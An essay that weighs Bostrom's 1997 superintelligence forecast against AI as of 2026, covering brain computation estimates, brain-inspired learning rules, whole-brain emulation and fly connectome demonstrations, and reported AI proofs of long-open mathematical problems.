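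A thought experiment shows what is wrong with this. Suppose someone had sent a modern language model with 100 billion adjustable connection strengths back to 2005. Such a model performs about $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations for each word or piece of a word it writes. Running it at $1.37 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s, Blue Gene/L could in principle have produced nearly 700 of these a second, much faster than anyone can read. But if training the model had taken $10^{26}$ FLOP, the limit that McCandlish gave for most of this year's Claude models, Blue Gene/L would have needed 23,000 years to train it. Even $10^{24}$ FLOP, the computation a brain does in a single human lifetime, would have taken 230 years.

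In 2005, programmers had enough computing power to run such a model, but they lacked both the computing power and the ideas to train one. Nobody can say how much of the wait was due to each shortage, because better ideas would have reduced the computation needed for training, and more computation would have let researchers test ideas sooner. The length of the wait so far doesn't show how much longer it will last, because it depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. The wait has been 21 years on one estimate and eight on another, and on the highest estimates it hasn't begun.

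The AI of 2026 provides new evidence, unavailable in 1997, about those high estimates. If the brain performs $10^{21}$ FLOP/s, the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra, about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, equals what one brain does in 11 days. If the brain performs $10^{25}$, it equals about a minute and a half. No person learns to write software in either time, let alone to complete a week's worth of professional work. A machine evidently does not need to reproduce the brain's complexity to do at least some human work, even if brains are as complex as those estimates imply. Someone who expects a long delay because the brain is so complex has to argue that the remaining abilities, such as judgement and dealing with people, depend on that complexity in a way that programming and mathematics do not.

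## Whether the software has to imitate the brain

Programmers can imitate the brain to different degrees. They can borrow a few principles, as the inventors of neural networks did. They can go further and copy the brain's learning rules and architecture, once neuroscientists know what these are. Or they can attempt whole brain emulation, which requires an extremely detailed map of a particular brain but no theory of how intelligence works.

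In 1997 Bostrom based his forecast on programmers copying what neuroscientists discovered, though "without necessarily modelling the brain in any biologically realistic way". He described the same path in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), but added that a full understanding of the brain was a very long way off.

How soon superintelligence could arrive depends partly on how closely the software has to imitate the brain. Researchers can borrow ideas from what is already known about the brain, but copying it requires discoveries that haven't been made yet. Emulating a human brain would take a wiring map with about half a million times as many neurons as the largest complete map so far, that of a fruit fly.

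### How the 1997 software forecast turned out

Bostrom correctly predicted that AI would learn mostly by itself instead of following hand-written rules, but he was wrong about which learning method would succeed and where its design would come from.

| What Bostrom expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Machines that learn will do better than hand-coded ones such as CYC | They did |
| Backpropagation will not scale to large networks | It trains the largest models of 2026 |
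| Hebbian learning, with a few other rules from the brain, may scale better | No leading AI company relies on it |
| Neuroscientists may know the brain's basic principles by about 2012 | They still don't know its learning rule |
| Cameras, microphones and robot limbs can supply experience | Language models learned mostly from text |
| The initial structure may need a lot of hand-coding | Language models mostly repeat one simple design, layer after layer |

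AlexNet, the image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to take up large neural networks, appeared in 2012, the year by which Bostrom had guessed that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain. It had about 650,000 neurons, instead of a few thousand, and 60 million adjustable connection strengths. Its makers trained it with backpropagation.

The difficulty he saw was real, though. Many early networks used units whose output changed at most a quarter as much as their input. Backpropagation multiplies the error by this slope at every layer. Unless strong connections make up for the loss, an error that travels back through ten layers shrinks to

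$$0.25^{10} \approx 10^{-6}$$

of its original size, and the early layers learn almost nothing. Engineers largely solved this with units that pass positive signals on unchanged, better starting values and shortcuts between layers. They also had faster chips and far more examples. Little of this depended on new discoveries about how brains learn.

Such discoveries have been slower than Bostrom hoped. In *The brain as a blueprint*, a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, Etter (2025) writes that the precise rule by which synapses change is still unknown. One candidate mechanism involves several kinds of inhibitory neuron. Some normally block signals in the branches of a larger neuron, which keeps its synapses from changing. When something important happens, such as a reward, another kind briefly silences the blocking neurons, and the synapses can change. This would combine a general signal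 that something mattered with local information about which synapses were involved. How the brain works out local errors remains unclear, and researchers are still trying to build similar circuits into deep networks.

### Why brains probably don't use backpropagation

Bostrom was also right that backpropagation is a poor description of the brain. To see why, consider how it assigns blame. If $\delta_l$ is the list of errors for the units in layer $l$, then

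$$\delta_l = \left(W_{l+1}^{\top}\, \delta_{l+1}\right) \odot f'(z_l),$$

where $W_{l+1}$ is the table of connection strengths from layer $l$ to the next, $\top$ means that the program uses this table in reverse, and $f'(z_l)$ is how strongly each unit reacts to a small change in its input. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Suppose a unit feeds an output through a connection of strength 0.5, and the output is too high by 2. If the unit's slope is 1, its share of the error is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

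A computer running backpropagation can look up a connection's strength whenever it needs it. A synapse generally carries signals one way, so a brain would need a second connection running back, and would have to keep the two equally strong as they changed. Neuroscientists have found no evidence of such exactly matched pairs. Backpropagation also separates training from use, which brains don't appear to do.

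Several methods avoid the need for exact pairs. Feedback alignment replaces $W_{l+1}^{\top}$ with a fixed table of random numbers. The forward connections gradually adjust until the random feedback pushes them in a useful direction. Another method gives the return connections the right sign but not the right strength, and in some cases it comes close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A third method sends back a target for each layer, and recent versions do nearly as well as backpropagation on some image tasks.

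These results make it more plausible that the brain does something roughly equivalent to backpropagation by other means. They give AI companies little reason to switch, because a method that nearly matches backpropagation would not make their systems more capable. Etter still describes backpropagation as the state of the art.

### What today's models owe to brain research

Engineers took the basic idea of a neural network from the brain. Etter's list of borrowed features includes neurons as units that pass on information, a response that isn't proportional to the input, and many layers. Engineers based convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, on the visual system, where early cells respond to simple features and later cells combine them. Attention, the ability to give some inputs more weight than others, also has a counterpart in the brain, though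 engineers designed the version in language models.

Most of these borrowings are old. Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, traced citations between the two fields for The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found a real and growing but narrow connection. Much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts, while neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI. He thinks the actual workings of recent AI owe neuroscience "surprisingly little."

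Citations may miss part of the influence, because people also carry ideas from one field to the other, as a commentary in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* section points out. One of them is David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and also works at Stanford. His interview in The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), covers how the fields grew apart and where they might meet again. The magazine's caption suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still contribute to AI in the long term.

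Sussillo was also among the 27 researchers, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who signed Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that faster progress in AI required investment in research combining it with neuroscience. ChatGPT came out a month later, and AI has since progressed very fast, mainly through larger training runs and better engineering. More neuroscience might have sped this up further, but fast progress didn't require it.

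Etter draws a more hopeful lesson from the history, arguing that most breakthroughs in AI took some inspiration from the brain and that the many failed attempts to copy it may simply reflect how little people understood about it. This may be true, but it makes the case for imitation hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on the neuroscience of the day while successes still count in imitation's favor.

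There is also evidence that most of the brain's details don't matter much for what it computes. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, review cases in which artificial networks, trained only to do a task, developed units that respond much like real neurons. For example, networks that learned to keep track of their own position arrived at the same mechanism that neuroscientists have found in the fly's internal compass, without being told to copy it.

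Whittington and Dorrell think a few simple constraints explain many such similarities. Two of them are that neurons can't fire at a negative rate and that firing costs energy. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, $x$ and $y$, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each neuron handles one quantity, their average activity adds up to $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. The neurons could also mix the quantities, with activities of

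$$\frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{x-y+1}{\sqrt{2}},$$

where the added 1 keeps the second neuron from going below zero. This code carries the same information with the same overall spread, but the average activity is 1.41, or 41 percent more. Saving energy therefore favors neurons that each have one clear job, in a brain or in a program.

Whittington and Dorrell tentatively guess that ion channels, the branches of neurons, the chemistry inside cells and even the exact timing of spikes usually matter less for the brain's algorithm. They admit that this is far from established, especially for vision, where nobody knows what algorithm the brain uses. Their argument also concerns what a trained brain does, not how it learns, so it gives less reason to think that a machine could learn as well as a person without these details.

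### The case for brain-inspired software

The brain still does several things better than any AI system. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), written after an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, emphasizes that people learn from less data, use far less energy and keep learning all their lives.

Language models train on far more words than a person encounters. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words in twenty years. A language model trained on ten trillion words processes nearly 70,000 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a child also learns by seeing, touching and talking to people, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. But these may be the advantages worth copying. Fellous and colleagues ask whether AI should start with basic concepts such as space, time and quantity,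 and go through something like a childhood.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip draws up to 700. This is partly because a digital computer simulates a neural network through a long series of calculations, whereas brain cells compute directly through their physics. Neuromorphic chips are designed to do the same in silicon, for instance with circuits that exchange brief pulses like those of neurons.

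Continuous learning is probably the most important of the three. A language model's connection strengths change during training but not during ordinary use. Later training on something new changes connections that also store older knowledge, so the model gets worse at what it already knew. People seem to avoid this by reorganizing their memories during sleep, and researchers have tried to imitate that process by having networks replay old examples while they learn new ones. Fellous and colleagues report that attempts to make language models learn continually still damage their earlier training. An AI can keep written notes or search old conversations, but this is more like looking up records than learning from experience.

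The workshop's participants also made a stronger claim, that general intelligence needs a body. They reason that every agent people agree is intelligent has a body. But every such agent is also made of living cells, and few people conclude that cells are necessary. The participants also suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that a body may be the key to the actual kind. Bostrom's definition doesn't distinguish the two, because it depends only on how well a system performs.

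People who want to imitate the brain more closely have so far shown less than people who train larger models. Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories, who contributed a statement to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, has worked with a colleague to use a neuromorphic chip to solve equations that engineers use to model physical systems. This is useful evidence about the hardware but provides little evidence about general intelligence. Flourish, a start-up that wants to build brain-inspired AI, raised $500 million in June 2026, which shows that investors find the idea promising but doesn't show that it works.

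Steven Byrnes, who criticized Dettmers's high estimate of the brain's computing power, theorizes that the brain has a large part, including the cortex, that learns almost everything from scratch, and a smaller inborn part that supplies drives and rewards. He thinks programmers would have to discover how the large part learns but could replace human drives with others. He expects such a system to be far more capable than language models and to need surprisingly little computing power. His case rests on neuroscience and argument, and he hasn't built such a system.

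### Machines need not learn as cheaply as people

A machine can learn very inefficiently and still end up better than any person. A 20-watt brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years, which would cost around $530 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If H100 chips running at full speed had done the estimated $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations that went into GPT-6 Astra, they would have used about 92 million kilowatt-hours, more than 17,000 times as much as the brain, at a cost of about $9 million. The actual bill would be several times higher, because chips rarely reach full speed and data centers need cooling. But even $50 million is very little for companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on infrastructure.

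A company also has to train a model only once. If the training took as much computation as 940 human lifetimes, and the company runs a million copies, the training comes to less than a thousandth of a lifetime per copy. People can't share an education this way, so every new doctor has to go through medical school.

This reply is very strong for energy and fairly strong for data, as long as more data exists or a computer can generate it. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself or attempt millions of proofs, but it can't practice on a million wars, and a politician handling a new kind of crisis may have only a few similar cases to learn from. In such fields, a system that needs many examples might never get enough of them. It might still do well by applying what it learned elsewhere, but only if its training carries over that broadly.

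The reply is weakest for continuous learning, because a machine that can't learn on the job lacks an ability that more spending doesn't automatically supply. Even so, a company could retrain its models every few weeks on the experience of all their copies. Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly the field changes and how much of the job consists of local knowledge. The solution doesn't have to come from the brain, since engineers could find their own, as they did for the vanishing errors in deep networks.

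### What became of Blue Brain

Emulation is the most literal kind of imitation, and people can easily mistake other models for it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish it from simulation. A simulation matches a system's behavior, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes of that behavior at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

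Bostrom saw emulation as an extreme version of learning from the brain. He noted in 2005 that a copy of a human mind on a fast computer would be "weakly superintelligent", or what his 2014 book calls a speed superintelligence. Speed alone might not meet his 1997 definition, because a fast copy of an average person could still lack the best scientists' creativity. But the copy's makers could study it far more easily than a living brain and try to improve it.

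The Blue Brain Project was the best-known early attempt to work toward emulating a whole brain. It began in 2005 with a plan to reproduce a column of 10,000 neurons within two or three years. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* recounts that its founder, Henry Markram, promised in a 2009 lecture to simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project adopted related goals in 2013, according to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. In 2015 Blue Brain published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a young rat's cortex. When it ended in December 2024, it had modeled parts of the rodent brain but had not emulated a whole one.

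The simulated tissue never did anything intelligent, so the project couldn't settle how much computing power is enough for human intelligence, which Bostrom had hoped it would do. Making the simulation more detailed didn't solve this problem. The project had to fill in most of the connections using statistical rules, because nobody had mapped the wiring of a whole mammalian brain.

### Why data holds emulation back

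Some computers are already fast enough for at least a simple emulation of a human brain. MxSchons GmbH's *Press & Media*, which accompanies the work of Zanichelli and colleagues, sums up their main finding as "Data is the bottleneck, not hardware or algorithms". Memory and the connections between chips still limit large simulations, but better computers wouldn't reveal how a particular brain is wired or how its neurons behave.

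Neuroscientists need data on both the brain's wiring and its activity. To map the wiring, they preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph these with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. To learn what the neurons do, they have to record them in a living animal, usually with its head held still. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with those in their web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

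| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | whole nervous system, about ten times | about half the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing under way | about 80 percent of the brain |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | whole brain | tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimeter, about 0.2 percent of the brain | about a million neurons |
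| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain | tiny samples, in hospital patients |

A map of a brain's wiring isn't enough to simulate it. Scientists published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, and models now reproduce some of its movements, but critics can still say that there is no convincing digital worm. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each synapse is or which chemicals affect it. Models with different settings can also produce the same recorded activity, so scientists often have to switch individual neurons on and off and see what changes to tell which settings are right. They very rarely have both recordings and a wiring map from the same animal.

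Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the first worm cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $1 billion, scientists would have to cut the cost to about a cent per neuron, even though human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

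Most of the cost comes from people correcting errors in the tracing. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate for the mouse of $200 to $300 million for imaging and $7 to $21 billion for correction. AI is rapidly reducing the need for human correction, so this cost could fall quickly. But imaging a whole human brain would produce one to three zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is $10^{21}$ bytes). Recording every neuron in a living mammal may also be physically impossible, so scientists would have to learn from small animals how to infer what a neuron does from its shape and chemistry, then apply the same rules to people.

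### The flies that play video games

The fruit fly is the best test so far, because scientists have mapped its whole brain and the wiring determines much of its behavior. In mammals, more depends on what the cortex has learned. A team of researchers and volunteers completed the first connectome, or wiring map, of an adult fly's brain in 2023. In September 2026 many people began experimenting with a newer connectome of a male fly from the Janelia research campus in Virginia. It covers about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so programmers can connect the simulated brain to a simulated body.

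Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains the simple model behind much of this work, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Each neuron has a voltage $V_i$ that follows

$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + I_i,$$

where $I_i$ is the input from other neurons, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the resting voltage and $\tau$ determines how fast the voltage returns to it. When $V_i$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. The effect of neuron $j$ on neuron $i$ is

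$$w_{ij} = c\,A_{ij},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, with a minus sign if they are inhibitory. The model uses the same $\tau$ and threshold for every neuron and a single constant $c$ for all 50 million synapses. Despite these crude assumptions, switching on the neurons that taste sugar activates the ones that make the fly eat. This is real evidence that wiring alone can explain some behavior.

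In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a simulated body. The company's video shows the simulated fly walking toward food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. According to Futurism, one of Eon's founders described the system as the first whole-brain emulation to close the loop from perception to action.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain and back. It reads only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and uses them somewhat like a steering wheel and an accelerator. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each command affects the body. The model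 largely leaves out learning and hunger, and the company calls the model's visual input "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes a reply that Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington released two weeks later. They connected the fly's body to the wiring of a worm, which has about 300 neurons, and trained a network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked, so a realistic walk is no evidence that a fly's brain is in control, because the training can make up for the wrong brain. Other researchers suggested that randomly connected neurons might work just as well. Shiu largely accepted the criticism, saying that the result was not a "full blown copy of a fly".

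The same problem affects most of the demonstrations from September, in which simulated flies appeared to play the games Beat Saber and Doom or to control a robot. Mineault examined the ones whose code he could find. The maker of the Beat Saber fly had trained it on a single song, and it couldn't play others because it made little use of what it saw. Other programmers had attached a flexible, trainable network to the connectome, or used backpropagation to change the strengths of the connectome's own connections. In these cases, most of the skill comes from machine learning, and the fly's wiring hardly matters. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that building a working loop from the senses to the muscles through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

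A better test would swap the fly's wiring for random wiring with the same number of neurons and train both versions equally. If the real wiring learns much faster, or handles situations that neither version trained on, it must contribute something. Another good test is predicting the activity of individual neurons. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that a simulation of the fly's visual system correctly predicted which neurons in living flies respond to different images.

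### Which kind of imitation could lead to superintelligence, and when

Borrowing a few principles from the brain is the only approach that has produced broadly capable AI. If superintelligence arrives within the next few years, it will almost certainly come from systems of this kind, and the date will depend on computing power, training methods and how well the systems learn the abilities they still lack. No discovery about the brain has to come first. These systems may not reach superintelligence, though, because nobody has yet shown that they can learn good judgement in unfamiliar situations.

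Copying the brain's learning rules could become important if existing training methods fall short. No one can reliably predict when this will be possible, because scientists don't know how much they have left to discover. Bostrom estimated about fifteen years, and nearly thirty have passed. A company could also copy just one mechanism, such as the way sleep protects old memories, and add it to a model that otherwise learns by backpropagation.

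Emulation is even further off. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars each. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reports that experts expect a human brain emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and their estimates are usually for one that runs for a few seconds. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Far more money would speed up the work, but an emulation that can learn for years needs accurate rules for how synapses change, which copying also requires and researchers still lack.

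AI could shorten these dates, as it already has for tracing neurons. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) looks back at predictions from 2014 and finds that forecasters of big neuroscience projects have often misjudged fast-moving technology. But even a very capable AI would have to wait for scientists or robots to slice and scan a brain, test the method on mice and measure how living neurons change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that this work would take several years after AGI, and probably couldn't be done in only several months. Advanced AI is therefore more likely to help people achieve emulation than to be first built that way.

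## How AI of 2026 compares with the best humans in science, practical wisdom and social skill

The AI systems of 2026 owe little to recent brain research, but they have done some things no human had managed. Judging how close they are to superintelligence requires comparing them with the best people in each field, including the three Bostrom named. Many studies instead compare AI with students or paid volunteers, a much lower standard.

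### Mathematical problems that the best humans had not solved

A famous open problem is a good test against the best humans, because many of them have already tried it. AI solved a remarkable number of such problems in 2026:

| Date | Result | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| May | disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years | OpenAI |
| around the start of August | ten major problems, including one about quantum games | OpenAI |
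| September | the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids | OpenAI |
| October 6 | 372 results, including the Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI |
| November 20 | the Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude |
| November 23 | Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI on the same day |

De Toffoli and Duede recount much of this sequence in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumors among mathematicians about where the Navier–Stokes proof came from, and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations.

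The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis puts every point where this function equals zero on a single line, where the real part of $s$ is 1/2. The primes then stay close to their expected pattern. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ is the standard estimate of that number, the hypothesis implies that

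$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

for every $x$ from 2,657 up. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate can be wrong by at most 1.1 million, or 0.003 percent.

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement, and several independent programs checked the logic. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will look back on this as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

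Three months earlier, Claude had tried the same problem and failed. An unreleased version did raise the proven minimum for the share of zeros that lie on the critical line, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker statement, that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1.

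### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes scientific creativity, but a proof might need more patience than creativity. The AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a better test of creativity, because an expert who had worked on the conjecture for years has described how the AI proved it.

In a unique game, each point of a network gets one of $k$ colors. Each link carries a rule that matches the colors at its two ends, so the color at one end determines the only color allowed at the other. If some coloring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes very hard if a few rules have to be broken. For every small $\varepsilon$, there is a number of colors $k$ for which it is NP-hard to distinguish

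$$\text{at least } 1-\varepsilon \text{ of the rules can hold} \quad \text{from} \quad \text{at most } \varepsilon \text{ of them can.}$$

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. A fast method from the 1990s can split any network into two groups so that the number of links between them is always at least 87.8 percent of the maximum possible. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

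In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", unlike the codes specialists had been using. Her account is strong evidence that the proof is original, since she knew the earlier approaches and had good reason to hope that one of them would work. She also found the proof so badly written that she needed AI to read it, and she guesses that a more natural one may exist.

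Other results in the same release support the same conclusion. AI found a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, using a completely different approach from the one behind earlier records. It also solved a problem about quantum computers that Aaronson and a colleague posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

Alpöge and Claude both contributed new ideas to the Riemann proof. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and picked the harder setting where they might work again. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Among other things, Claude suggested chaining together about $\sqrt{X}$ copies of a difficult construction to handle a sum of length $X$, or about a thousand copies for a sum of a million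 terms. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

### How far ahead of the best mathematicians AI is

No living mathematician has a record like AI's in 2026, even over a whole career. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that OpenAI's August results included a problem that he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school and that had led to some of his proudest work. Humans were still making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result after hearing rumors of the AI proof.

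The VP ≠ VNP result makes it harder to credit a single lucky run, because two companies announced proofs on the same day. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, they are

$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc.$$

For larger tables both have a huge number of terms, but the minus signs allow a shortcut for the determinant. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent has no such shortcut, so that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, the number of rows. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of

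$$e^{c(\ln n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant $c$, and OpenAI's gives a slightly weaker one with 5/4 in place of 4/3. A fixed power $n^k$ equals $e^{k \ln n}$, so both minimums eventually overtake it, however large $k$ is. Mathematicians had long treated this conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

However, companies choose which results to announce. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that the company had also tried other major problems without success (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). If AI attempts a thousand problems and solves the 372 that happen to suit it, a list of successes won't show what kinds of problem it can't solve. The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection, because people had named it in advance as a sign of very advanced AI. In November, a week before the proof,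 Metaculus users still expected it to come in 2035.

In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) calls the October release a watershed, but says it made very little progress on the central problems of the Langlands program, a set of conjectures that connect distant parts of number theory. He wrote this before the Riemann proof.

FrontierMath has the advantage that its problems were fixed before the models tried them. Specialists wrote the research-level problems in Tier 4, its hardest level. The best Tier 4 score in July 2025 was about 5 percent. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the revised version in September 2026. Each problem demands expertise in its own area, so it is very unlikely that any one person could match this score.

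AI is therefore better than the best individual humans at proving theorems that someone has already stated, probably by enough to count as "much smarter" in this field. In some areas it has outdone whole research communities that had worked for decades, which is close to the standard Genewein and colleagues set for artificial superintelligence. The main reservation is that people chose the problems and, at least in Alpöge's case, part of the approach.

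### The medallists' objection

On September 11, before most of these results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against how AI companies were using their subject. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medalists accepted that AI could solve major open problems in many fields, but said that the push to solve them as a benchmark harms mathematics.

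They argue that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of understanding. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the declaration, famous problems serve as landmarks. When a person solves one, someone has usually found a new concept or method, which others then simplify until students can learn it. A company that quickly produces true-or-false verdicts reaches the landmark without gaining that understanding.

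McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that no human has read through the 17 million lines of the AI-produced Riemann proof, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further, arguing that what AI produced is not really a proof because a proof has to give people insight.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He grants that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that standards for understanding have changed before. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, even though its proof takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis supports his view, because human experts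 were able to understand it.

The objection is a good one about what mathematics is for, but it is weaker as an objection to AI's ability. Bostrom's definition doesn't require that people understand what a superintelligence does, and we should expect them to struggle. But explaining mathematics is also an ability, and the AI of 2026 is bad at it. Calegari calls OpenAI's papers "atrociously written" and says some are wrong. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that OpenAI spread 372 results over 719 documents without proper credit for earlier ideas, and that the documents contain errors serious enough for a retraction. A good mathematician who had found the same proofs would have explained them far better.

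Nobody has run a careful contest in explanation, though. OpenAI may not have tried very hard, since Moshkovitz got useful help from its model in reading the paper. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) suggests giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show why someone would think of each step. If mathematicians agreed on how to judge these, they could also compare people's explanations with AI's.

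### Whether AI can choose good questions

A great scientist also decides what is worth asking. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his own that he knew was true as soon as he thought of it and that was straightforward to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to state.

People posed every famous problem that AI solved in 2026. This is weaker evidence than it seems that AI can't pose such problems, because a problem becomes famous by staying open for a long time, and AI this capable is too new to have posed one. Finding out whether it can would require examining the questions it poses.

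The nearest thing to a test of whether AI can propose good research problems is METR's task of designing new tests of AI, at which the models failed. That counts against AI, but it covers only one type of question in one field. A better experiment would have leading mathematicians and an AI each propose twenty problems, hide who proposed which, and let specialists choose the ones to work on. Five years later, researchers could count how many led to further results. The wait might be much shorter now that AI can solve many problems in days.

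### Physics and biology

A calculation in theoretical physics is nearly as easy to check as a proof. Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations with definite answers in *TheoPhysEval*. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3 per calculation. A world expert would typically need up to about a day for each. Several of the model's answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained mistakes.

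The test had only 50 problems, so the model's true success rate could be as low as 89 percent. It is still clearly cheaper and faster than the experts, and the mistakes in their solutions suggest it is at least as accurate. But someone had already turned each problem into a well-defined calculation, and that step often involves most of the physics.

Biology is harder to judge because discoveries usually depend on experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

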